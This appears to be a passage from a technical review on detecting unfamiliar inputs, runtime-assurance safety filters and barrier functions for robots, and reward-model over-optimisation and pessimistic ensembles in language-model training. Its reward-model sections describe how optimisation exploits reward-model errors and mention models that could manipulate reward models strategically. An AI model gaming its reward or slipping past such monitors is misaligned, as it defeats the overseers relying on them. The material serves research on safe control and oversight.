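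Detection is learnable under some conditions. If every novel input is more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar one, a detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It never misses a novel input, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as the training data grow. Similar results have also been proved for cases where familiar and novel inputs don't overlap and the density of either the familiar or the novel data changes smoothly.

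The number of examples needed to cover a space with balls of radius τ grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as it does when covering the poses of a robot arm. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that familiar and novel inputs may be well separated in a trained network's feature space, which can have far fewer relevant dimensions. They were not well separated for the classifier trained on data without dogs. The theorems therefore don't rule out useful detectors, but designers need a reason to believe that the novel inputs they expect are far from the familiar data in the chosen features.

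### Tests on photographs

Recent comparisons show how much a detector's performance depends on the kind of novelty. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents 655 photographs from the ImageNet validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish mislabeled in ImageNet as an electric ray. The researchers tested 21 detectors on each of eight image classifiers, with thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar images. The best combination of detector and classifier missed 64.4% of the novel images. Detectors based on variants of the Mahalanobis distance performed best for six of the eight classifiers.

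They also ran the most accurate classifier on 14 other collections of novel images. The following table lists some of these collections, with the best detector for each.

| Novel images | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, checked by hand for familiar objects | 16.9% |
| Textures | 21.2% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

Fi-ImageNet-1k is an unusually hard test, because people had already mistaken every image in it for one of the 1,000 classes. However, choosing the best detector after seeing the results makes every row look better than a designer could expect in use. One classifier's detection rates ranged from 1% to 65%, so a single rate is weak evidence of how a gate will perform on other unfamiliar inputs.

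No detector is best for every model. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a test by Krumpl and colleagues in which none of 21 detectors was best for all 56 versions of an image classifier. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's own method uses the arrangement of a network's features to predict a shortlist of good detectors, without needing any novel images. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the ideal choice was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector, but a designer would still have to find the best one on the list. The choice may matter less for large models. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the Mahalanobis distance and more complex detectors perform increasingly alike as pretrained models grow.

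### Examples of novel inputs

Designers can respond to the objections by giving the detector examples of what it should detect. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to assign equal probability to every class when it is given sample outliers, as Hein and colleagues did with noise images. Designers can instead add an "anything else" class.

The outlier examples mainly help a network detect new inputs that resemble them. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then detected bottles and cans well but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. In another test, outlier exposure improved the detection of most kinds of new object but lowered accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%, because it taught the network to be unsure too often. Shah (2026), in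 *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, compared six methods on photographs of plant diseases, and the best one fine-tuned the network for detection without reducing its accuracy on ordinary familiar images.

Rozumnyi and colleagues measured how much it would help to know the novelties in advance, using eight models that compare images with words. An image counts as novel if it matches a list of other things better than it matches the names of the familiar classes. The first row of this table uses no list and takes the best of seven other scores. The remaining rows differ only in the list they use.

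| List of other things | Average share of novel images missed |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8% |
| Words from a general dictionary | 74.6% |
| Lookalikes of each class, written by a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the novel objects | 13.8% |

No designer would have the correct names, but the last row shows that these models' features contain most of the necessary information. This partly answers the objection that familiar and novel inputs have the same features, though designers still don't know which differences to look for. A list of close lookalikes closes some of the gap, and could be practical wherever designers can name the hazards missing from their training data.

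### Scores tied to the decision

Another approach is to measure whether an input's novelty could change the decision, rather than measuring novelty in general. Suppose two networks estimate a robot's distance from an obstacle, and the robot must stay at least 10 cm away. Estimates of 2 m and 3 m differ by a metre, but both permit the motion. Estimates of 8 cm and 12 cm differ by only 4 cm, but only the second permits it. A score based on the size of the disagreement would send the first case to the fallback instead of the second. Counting how many networks permit the motion avoids this error, but misses cases in which all the networks make the same mistake.

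*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) uses disagreement to look for harmful shifts in the inputs of models that make predictions from tables of data. Its test computes a statistic for a batch of new inputs and compares it with the same statistic for familiar batches. Such a test can warn an operator that conditions have changed, but it can't show whether a single action is safe.

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) compared several scores by how well they predicted whether robots that imitate human demonstrations would fail a task. It set the thresholds with a form of conformal prediction that lets them vary over the course of a task. A learned score called logpZO was consistently the best, and the method detected kinds of failure for which it had no examples. This comparison is more relevant to a safety gate than a test on unrelated photographs because it measures how well the scores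 predict robot failures. Calibration without failure data can limit only false alarms, so the share of failures the method catches is an experimental result rather than a guarantee.

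## Backup controllers and treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

A high novelty score means that a robot's predictions may be wrong, but the robot still needs a safe action and enough time to take it. Engineers had this problem with complicated software long before they used neural networks for control, and they handled it by keeping a simple controller in reserve. A newer approach trains the safety function to treat unfamiliar states as unsafe, so that the robot turns back before it reaches them.

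### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 article by Lui Sha and describes it as a way for a system to keep the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list through an interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items. They then check that the result is in order, which takes only one pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always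 correct, however bad the fast program is.

Commands to a machine are harder to check because the correct command is usually unknown. Sha proposes checking the state a command would lead to. The switch rejects any command that might make the machine unstable and lets the rest through, even poor ones. The Boeing 777 works similarly. Its normal controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

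Because the safety argument doesn't rely on the complex component, that component can be anything, including a neural network or a person. Sha gives the example of a patient who controls a painkiller pump after surgery. The argument does require that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the switch or the simple controller, and that the simple controller runs on time and works despite every fault the designers have allowed for.

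Engineers often use the term runtime assurance for designs like this, in which a trusted monitor and backup keep an untrusted controller safe during operation. An example with a learned component is the taxiing aircraft that stops using its vision network when a detector finds an anomaly.

### Recoverable states

A state is recoverable if the backup controller can still prevent a failure from there. Suppose the robot from the earlier braking example, which needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s, is driving towards a wall at that speed. In general, stopping from speed v with deceleration a takes a distance of v²/(2a), and a is 2 m/s² here. With d as the distance to the wall, the state is recoverable only if

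B = d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

The switch has to act before B reaches zero, because it checks the state only at intervals. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and the unverified controller can accelerate at up to 1 m/s². Before the next check, the robot could travel 20.5 cm and reach 2.1 m/s, and it would then need another 110 cm to stop. The backup must take over if the wall is closer than about 131 cm.

Recoverability also depends on what the backup can do in the current conditions. If a wet floor halves the robot's braking force, the robot needs 2 m to stop, and a switch designed for a dry floor will trigger too late. Even a verified backup can therefore fail on unfamiliar inputs if the verification assumed familiar conditions.

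### Barrier functions and the smallest correction

The function B above is a simple control barrier function. This is a safety function that is zero or more on a set of safe states that the robot can always stay in. In each of these states, the robot must have an available action u that satisfies

Ḃ(x, u) + γ·B(x) ≥ 0

Here Ḃ is the rate at which B changes when the robot takes action u in state x, and γ is a positive constant. B can fall quickly while it is large, but must fall more slowly as it approaches zero and can't fall at all once it reaches zero. In the example, full braking always satisfies this condition because it shrinks the distance to the wall and the stopping distance at the same rate.

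A filter based on a barrier function looks for the smallest correction to the proposed action:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to Ḃ(x, u) + γ·B(x) ≥ 0

For the braking robot, u is the acceleration, and the condition becomes u ≤ a·(γB/v − 1). The limits below use γ = 1 per second and a speed of 2 m/s.

| Distance to the wall | B | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | 1 m/s² |
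| 3 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² (half braking) |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

If the controller proposes accelerating at 0.5 m/s², the filter allows this at 4 m but replaces it with half braking at 2 m. A Simplex switch would intervene later and replace the action completely.

The calculation is fast for machines whose motion depends linearly on the action, running around 1,000 times a second according to *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023). Finding the barrier function is harder. The designer needs a set of states that the robot can always stay in and a function that satisfies the condition there. This set generally differs from the set of states with positive clearance. Few machines have a formula as simple as the braking one, so researchers train networks to provide the function. Like any other learned safety function, these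 networks can be wrong in unfamiliar states.

### Unsafe examples from unlikely actions

Castañeda and colleagues trained a barrier function from recordings that contained only safe behaviour. To create unsafe examples, they first trained a network on the recordings to estimate how likely each action is in a given state. They then drew random actions in the recorded states and kept the unlikely ones. They used a learned model of the robot's motion to predict the state one time step after each of these actions, and labelled that state as unsafe.

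The barrier network learns to give positive values to recorded states and negative values to generated states, and to satisfy the barrier condition for recorded actions. The method needs no definition of danger, but the recordings must not include any state from which failure was already inevitable.

The two tests used simulated camera images. In one, a robot had to cross a room with an obstacle in the middle, and its controller simply headed for the goal. In the other, a controller drove a car straight ahead in a corridor with right-angled turns. The table gives the share of time spent in collision, which in the room test also includes time outside the room's limits. The middle two rows use the best of three thresholds.

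| Filter | Room | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.72% | 81.00% |
| Avoid actions whose outcome an ensemble disagrees on | 42.88% | 78.60% |
| Avoid unlikely actions | 2.48% | 8.78% |
| In-distribution barrier | 0.28% | 1.56% |

The barrier also interfered less than the filter that avoids unlikely actions. Its total correction, a sum of squared changes to the actions, was 109 in the room and 278 in the corridor, compared with 189 and 751 for the filter. These differences are large, but each test had only 20 runs.

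However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the two simpler filters, because they have no fallback in the states where they most need one. They search 200 random actions for one that meets the threshold, and if none does, they let the original action through.

Castañeda and colleagues acknowledge that their filter doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay in familiar states, because training encourages the barrier condition only at a finite number of points.

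Another weakness is that an unlikely action can lead to a safe state. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, found this when they tested the method on a two-dimensional navigation task. The recorded paths were close together, so the states the method labelled unsafe overlapped with states that other recordings showed to be safe. For a controller that imitated the recordings, the filter cut collisions from 21.8% of runs to 3.4%, but it also cut the share of runs that reached the goal from 96.2% to 9.6%.

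### Lower scores for untried actions

Tabbara and Sibai instead lower the scores of unfamiliar states without labelling them unsafe. Their method needs recordings of both safe and unsafe behaviour, with labels. They train the barrier network on these in much the usual way, but add a term to the loss:

L_c = w · average over safe states x of [ τ · ln Σ_v exp(B(x_v)/τ) ]

Here x_v is the state that a learned motion model predicts after a random action v, and w is the weight of the term. The expression in brackets is a soft maximum, which is close to the highest score B(x_v) when τ is small. If the scores are 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5 and τ is 0.1, the soft maximum is 0.90, and the term almost entirely lowers the score of the state that scored 0.9. Other terms keep the scores of recorded safe states high, so a state keeps a high score mainly if the recordings support it.

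The idea comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns from a fixed dataset and lowers the estimated value of actions missing from it. CQL also raises the values of recorded actions. Tabbara and Sibai left this out because other terms already determine the scores of recorded states, and their barriers generally worked better without it.

They tested the resulting conservative barriers on navigation from overhead images, with 50 runs for each combination of controller and filter. One controller imitated all the recordings, and the other only the safe ones.

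| Filter | All recordings: collisions | All recordings: reached goal | Safe recordings: collisions | Safe recordings: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 98% | 22% | 92% |
| Plain learned barrier | 6% | 68% | 16% | 78% |
| In-distribution barrier | 14% | 96% | 10% | 98% |
| Conservative barrier | 0% | 86% | 0% | 94% |

The conservative barrier was the safest with both controllers, and it let the robot reach the goal more often than the plain barrier did. With a third controller, which headed directly for the goal, the robot still collided in 4% of runs.

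In two further tests, simulated hopping and swimming robots had to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. The benchmark converts violations into a cost and treats anything below 1 as safe. Averaged over five controllers, the swimmer's cost was 1.49 without a filter and 0.59 with the conservative barrier, while its reward fell by about 6%. The plain barrier raised the cost to 2.34 and the in-distribution barrier to 5.1, so a learned filter can be worse than none. With one of the five controllers, the cost stayed above 1 for both robots even with the conservative barrier.

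Tuning may partly explain the in-distribution barrier's poor results. Tabbara and Sibai used the same general settings for all three barriers, but they report that the in-distribution barrier often needs them readjusted. The choice of data could also matter more than the filter. A swimmer that imitated all the recordings had a cost of 0.94 even with the conservative barrier, while one that imitated only the safe recordings had a cost of 0.12 with no filter and a slightly higher reward.

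### The cost of caution in usable space

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, object that conservative barriers "substantially underestimate the true safe region". A robot with such a barrier would avoid places where it could work safely. Their alternative gives each state the lower of its current safety margin ℓ(x) and the barrier's value at the next state x′ after the best action:

B(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over actions of B(x′) }

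The recordings don't include the outcome of every action, so the researchers estimate the maximum with expectile regression, which gives high outcomes more weight than low ones. Suppose half the recorded actions from a state lead to a value of 1 and half to a value of 0. The ordinary average is 0.5, but expectile regression with a weight of 0.9 on high outcomes gives 0.9. Because this estimate uses only recorded actions, training never evaluates the barrier on the outcomes of unrecorded ones, and it needs no labels for unfamiliar states.

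The barriers were compared on a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle. The safe region was measured by simulating the car from many starting states.

| Barrier | Size of safe region | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81.92% | 92.48% |
| In-distribution | 83.32% | 92.87% |
| Conservative | 90.94% | 93.56% |
| V-OCBF | 92.57% | 98.28% |

These figures give the objection only limited support. The conservative barrier's region is 1.6 percentage points smaller than V-OCBF's. The obstacle covers 3% of the area, so no method could reach 100%. The in-distribution barrier lags by more than nine points, but excessive caution may not be the reason. A barrier that is too permissive can also shrink the region, because starting states that lead to a crash presumably don't count as safe. The plain barrier has no penalty for unfamiliar states, yet its region is the smallest.

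The higher share of safe runs is a better argument for V-OCBF. Part of the gain may come from keeping the learned motion model out of training, since both the in-distribution and the conservative barrier depend on one there. When Tayal and colleagues trained a similar barrier with a learned motion model, the share of safe runs fell to 94.64%.

V-OCBF has no mechanism to make the barrier cautious in unfamiliar states. It avoids misleading training targets, but if the robot reaches a state unlike the training data, the barrier's value is whatever the network extrapolates.

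### Labels for the moments before a collision

Familiarity can also help with states that are hard to label. In the last second or so before a recorded collision, the robot passes from recoverable to unrecoverable states, but the recording doesn't show when. Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, label such a state safe only if some action leads to a familiar next state that the barrier rates as safe, and unsafe otherwise. Without the familiarity condition, a barrier that wrongly rates unfamiliar states as safe could produce false safe labels and then be trained on them.

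The method was trained on 40 minutes of manual driving and tested on a wheeled robot among pedestrians. The robot succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, compared with 14 for a standard neural barrier and 26 for the best conventional navigation software in the comparison. The advantage over the standard barrier is clear, but the two-run lead over the navigation software could easily be chance.

The method failed only when pedestrians moved in ways unlike the training data, even though the robot also checks whether states are familiar when it chooses its actions. This check may have partly contributed to the failures. It uses two classifiers, one lenient and one strict, and accepts a state only if both classify it as safe. This rejects states that are hard to classify, but both classifiers can still confidently classify a state as safe when it is unlike anything in the data.

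### Novelty as a kind of failure

UNISafe, the safety filter by Seo and colleagues, includes unfamiliar states in its definition of failure. Its world model, a learned simulator, compresses camera images into a list of numbers z and predicts how an action will change z. A value function V(z), with the same kind of recursion as V-OCBF, estimates the worst safety margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can. A backup policy learns to choose actions that keep V as high as possible. At each step, the filter predicts the result of the proposed action and replaces the action with the backup policy's choice if V would be too low.

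Without a novelty term, this design has the problem described earlier, where the simulator moved a car from a forbidden region to a safe spot. UNISafe therefore counts a state as a failure if a classifier recognises it as one or if the prediction that led to it is too unfamiliar:

ℓ(z) < 0 or u > ε

Here ℓ(z) is the score of the failure classifier, u is the novelty score and ε is its threshold. The safety margin becomes

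min{ ℓ(z), κ·(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. Suppose the classifier gives a comfortable score of 0.8, but u is 1.5, ε is 1 and κ is 1. The margin is then −0.5, and the state counts as a failure.

Seo and colleagues use this combined margin to compute both the value function and the backup policy. The filter therefore treats a familiar state as unsafe if the robot can no longer avoid reaching an unfamiliar one. This gives the filter time to act, whereas a gate that only compared the current novelty score with a threshold would often act later. The backup policy also learns to steer towards states that the simulator can predict.

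The novelty score measures how much five or ten small networks disagree when they predict the next z from the current z and the action, excluding disagreement due to noise. The score takes the action into account because the simulator's wrong predictions often look like familiar states. Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal prediction on held-out recordings, so that the score for familiar behaviour rarely exceeds it.

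### The choice of score and threshold

One study compared novelty scores on a simulated car whose 1,000 training trajectories never entered the forbidden region. The correct classification of each state can be computed exactly for this car, so the researchers could check which states each filter got right.

| Novelty score | Safe states accepted | Unsafe states stopped | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
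| Disagreement, noise removed | 93.1% | 95.1% | 96.7% |
| Plain disagreement | 88.8% | 97.2% | 93.8% |
| Largest predicted noise | 78.5% | 88.1% | 79.0% |
| Density of state and action | 98.1% | 87.7% | 76.9% |
| Density of state alone | 99.3% | 56.2% | 64.0% |

The last row confirms that a score that ignores the action misses many dangerous predictions. The gap between the first two rows is small, probably because this car's motion has little noise.

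The threshold matters as much as the score. Seo and colleagues used conformal calibration to set a threshold that worked well, stopping 95.1% of unsafe states and accepting 93.1% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states stopped to 43.9%, while lowering it by the same amount cut the share of safe states accepted only to 85.2%. A designer who is unsure of the threshold should therefore choose a lower one, at least for this car.

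In another test, the car had to avoid a central obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 trajectories that stayed out of all unrecoverable states, plus a varying number of random trajectories. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe states. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Random trajectories | Without the novelty term | With the novelty term |
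|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The novelty term helps a great deal when the data contain few failures, but adds nothing once they contain enough. It substitutes for examples of failure, so it is useful when those are expensive or harmful to collect.

This test also needed an exception to the rule that unfamiliar states are unsafe. The car could safely avoid the obstacle by driving out of the mapped area, but the filter would have penalised this because the states outside were unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues therefore used the car's true position to switch off the novelty penalty there. A designer can make such exceptions only for regions known in advance to be safe, and a robot that relies on cameras may not have access to its true position.

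### Pulling out a block

In the main simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The training data were 3,000 trajectories, both safe and unsafe, and each filter ran from 1,000 random starting conditions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Steps changed by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
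| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| Trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 13.5% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |
| CQL | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2.3% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 54.8% |

Adding the novelty term to the filter for known failures cut failures from 30% to 20%, so UNISafe reduces risk but is far from guaranteeing safety. The term also raised unfinished runs from 1% to 8% and made the filter change about five times as many of the controller's actions. A human controller could find that much interference annoying.

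Whether UNISafe's fewer failures justify its extra unfinished runs depends on how bad a failure is. If a failure is k times as bad as an unfinished run, UNISafe beats the filter for known failures when 0.10·k > 0.07, or k > 0.7, which covers almost any realistic case. By the same calculation, the version with plain disagreement, which left 28% of runs unfinished, beats standard UNISafe only if k exceeds 10, and its two-point advantage in failures could be chance.

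UNISafe also reduced failures when Seo and colleagues varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. The original controller failed in 52% of runs without a filter, 49% with the filter for known failures and 22% with UNISafe. They also tried a controller that imitated 200 safe demonstrations. On the standard blocks, the filter for known failures raised that controller's failure rate from 44% to 51%, while UNISafe cut it to 15% but left 28% of runs unfinished.

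### Why general pessimism did worse

CQL and COMBO (a related method that also uses the simulator's predictions) lower the value of actions that the data don't support, without measuring novelty. The COMBO filter changed more than half of the actions, yet failures were as common as with no filter. Seo and colleagues explain that the penalty distorts the values, so zero no longer marks the boundary between safe and unsafe states, which the filter relies on. They had to use calibration data to choose a new cut-off, and the results were still poor.

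This seems to conflict with the good results of the conservative barrier, which also borrows from CQL. However, Tabbara and Sibai keep separate loss terms that push the barrier's value above zero on labelled safe states and below zero on labelled unsafe ones, which helps to fix where the boundary lies. Their tasks were also simpler than handling blocks from camera images. Either difference could be responsible, since no test compares the two methods on the same task.

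Seo and colleagues also trained a controller on fixed data with half the novelty score subtracted from its reward, instead of using the score in a filter. It failed in 63% of runs on the standard blocks and 95% on the varied ones. Adding UNISafe cut these rates to 26% and 36%. A large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, whereas a filter enforces its threshold regardless of reward. The same can happen when a language model is trained against a reward model with a similar penalty.

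### A real Jenga tower

In the hardware test, a robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data were 720 trajectories: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements without contact. Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower, this time with a filter in place. The tower fell in 4 of the 50 replays with UNISafe and in 41 with the filter for known failures. They had given that filter a stricter cut-off to make the comparison fairer.

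This is the strongest result for the novelty term, and it comes from a physical robot. But every replayed sequence was dangerous, so the rates don't measure how often the filter would obstruct good moves. UNISafe changed 19% of the steps, compared with 8% for the other filter. A person who operated the arm through UNISafe could still tilt and pull blocks freely, which is encouraging but isn't a measured success rate. The blocks were also arranged the same way throughout, apart from small shifts in position.

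### When the backup is unfamiliar too

Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a safe and familiar state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear while it works. Their statistical guarantee covers only the novelty detector's false alarms on familiar data, not the whole system, which also depends on the simulator, the value function and the backup policy. They add that the simulator can be wrong even where the detector finds nothing unusual.

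UNISafe has the same layout as Simplex but lacks its verified parts. The value function that triggers the switch and the policy that takes over both learn from the same simulator, so an error in the simulator can make both wrong. If the filter wrongly rates a state as recoverable, the backup policy probably has no good action there either.

To catch some of these cases, Seo and colleagues have the robot halt and ask for a person as a last resort, when the proposed action looks unsafe and the backup action also has a novelty score above the threshold. In the Jenga task, changing the colour of the target block didn't trigger a halt, because the simulator could still predict what would happen, but a much larger change to the scene did.

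Halting works for an arm fixed to a table, which can usually hold still until someone arrives. A drone or a car on a motorway can't simply stop, so it needs a backup controller, preferably a verified one that doesn't use the learned simulator. The system must also switch early enough for that controller to recover.

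## Pessimistic scores and rule-based fallbacks for reward models

A robot usually meets unfamiliar states by chance, and a good filter steers it away from them. But training a language model against a reward model tends to find strange kinds of answers that score too high and make them common.

Even simple selection has this effect. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward score. Suppose one answer in 200 is bad but outscores every good answer. The reward model would look 99.5% reliable on a random test set. But with 512 answers, there is a 92% chance that at least one is bad, in which case the system will return a bad answer.

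### Measurements of over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means pushing a learned score so far that true quality falls. Measuring it with human raters would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans. They used its "gold" scores to label 100,000 comparisons between answers, trained proxy reward models on 90% of these, and then optimised language models against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

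They measured how far each language model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves, where a and b are constants fitted for each proxy and method:

best-of-N: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·ln d)

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, so the whole gain is lost at twice the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

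Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to answers outside the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better because this was true in its data, and training then makes answers too long. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy score can't explain the fall, because selecting for a high proxy score would still raise the gold score, only by less than expected. If the noise and the gold score had equal variance, half of any gain in proxy score would be a gain in gold score.

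Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model didn't over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues caution that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model strategically, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

A more recent study looks at how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain over the starting model is at most

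σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the second term is about 6.4. Allowing a divergence above 6.4 then doesn't raise the bound, and doubling the data raises this limit only to 7.1.

In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(ln M), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that extra data helps slowly. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers sampled from a fixed model, without training a language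 model, and used no human preferences.

Their theory also suggests a good default score for unfamiliar answers. The ideal proxy in their proof scores each answer by its expected reward given the comparisons, so an answer that appears in none of them gets the average score. Optimising against this proxy can't lower the expected true reward. Real reward models have no such default, and ordinary training doesn't stop them from scoring an unfamiliar answer far above average.

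### The fallback built into the KL penalty

Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the language model as it was before this stage. The aim is to find the policy π, meaning the language model's distribution over answers, that maximises

average of r(y) over answers from π − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward score of answer y, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. To solve this, define

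π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·ln Z. Substituting this for r(y) turns the objective into

β·ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. It multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(difference in score/β).

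Suppose β is 1, every familiar answer scores 2, and 10% of the reference model's answers to a prompt are unfamiliar. The result depends on how the reward model scores the unfamiliar ones.

| Score of unfamiliar answers | Change in their odds | Their share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 20 times higher | 69% |
| 2 | none | 10% |
| 0 | about 7 times lower | 1.5% |

If the unfamiliar answers score low, training makes them rarer than in the reference model. If they also all score the same, training doesn't change their proportions relative to each other, so the reference model is the fallback. An answer with an average score doesn't become more common, because π* raises an answer's probability only if its score exceeds β·ln Z, which is at least the average score under the reference model.

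This fallback is only as safe as the reference model. If a fifth of the reference model's unfamiliar answers are harmful, a fifth of the trained model's will be too, although these harmful answers fall from 2% of all answers to 0.3%. The fallback helps less on an unfamiliar prompt, because every answer to it may be unfamiliar. All the answers then get the same score, and the trained model behaves exactly like the reference model.

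The protection also depends on β. For an answer with a probability of one in a million to become as common as a familiar one, its score must be higher by β·ln(1,000,000), which is about 13.8 points if β is 1 and 1.4 points if β is 0.1. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score reached at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

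Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula without a separate reward model. It treats β·ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the score of an answer and trains the language model directly on human comparisons. DPO is still prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. A correction for answer length didn't help and may have made over-optimisation worse.

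### Ensembles and distributions of rewards

Pessimism can produce the low scores that this fallback needs. The designer trains several reward models and lowers an answer's score when they disagree about it. The final score is commonly the ensemble's lowest score, or its average minus a multiple of the variance.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that these rules are versions of one formula. They treat the reward of an answer as a probability distribution and imagine an adversary who can shift it towards low values but pays a cost for each shift. The resulting pessimistic reward is

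−β·ln(average of exp(−r/β))

This approaches the plain average of the scores as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β).

Suppose four of five reward models score an unfamiliar answer 5 and the fifth scores it 0, while all five score a familiar answer 2. With β = 1 in both the reward formula and the KL penalty, the rules compare as follows.

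| Rule | Score of unfamiliar answer | Its odds against the familiar answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.0 | 7.4 times higher |
| Pessimistic formula | 1.6 | 1.5 times lower |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.5 | 1.6 times lower |
| Lowest score | 0 | 7.4 times lower |

One dissenting model is enough to reverse the decision under every rule except the average. But the variance rule can overshoot. With β = 0.5, it gives 4 − 5 = −1, which is lower than any of the five scores, while the exact formula gives 0.8. A variance estimated from five models is also unreliable, with a typical error of about 71%.

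If all five models wrongly score the answer at 5, every rule returns 5. This is a realistic concern because the models often share training data and a starting network. Hahami and colleagues present no new experiments, but they summarise earlier ones. Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic ensembles reduced over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensemble members can share the same faults. Taking the lowest score sometimes worked less well than taking the average when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

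Reward models in an ensemble can also disagree in ways that don't affect which answer they prefer. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that human comparisons determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. If one reward model scores two answers 2 and 5 and another scores them 12 and 15, both rate the second answer 3 points higher, but their scores for each answer differ by 10. Designers can reduce this problem by subtracting each model's average score for the prompt before measuring disagreement.

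A distributional reward model avoids the extra computation of an ensemble by having one network return a distribution of scores for each answer. One version keeps a trained network and replaces its last layer with a Bayesian one, which gives a mean and a variance in a single pass. The variance helps only if it is large where the reward model is wrong. A normal distribution also can't represent a split such as four scores of 5 and one of 0.

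Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula that averages over the uncertainty with no adversary. Its uncertainty term has the opposite sign, so uncertainty raises the score. In the example, the unfamiliar answer would score 4.8 instead of 1.6. Accounting for uncertainty doesn't by itself make scores cautious, so a designer has to choose pessimism deliberately, for instance because training will exploit the reward model's mistakes.

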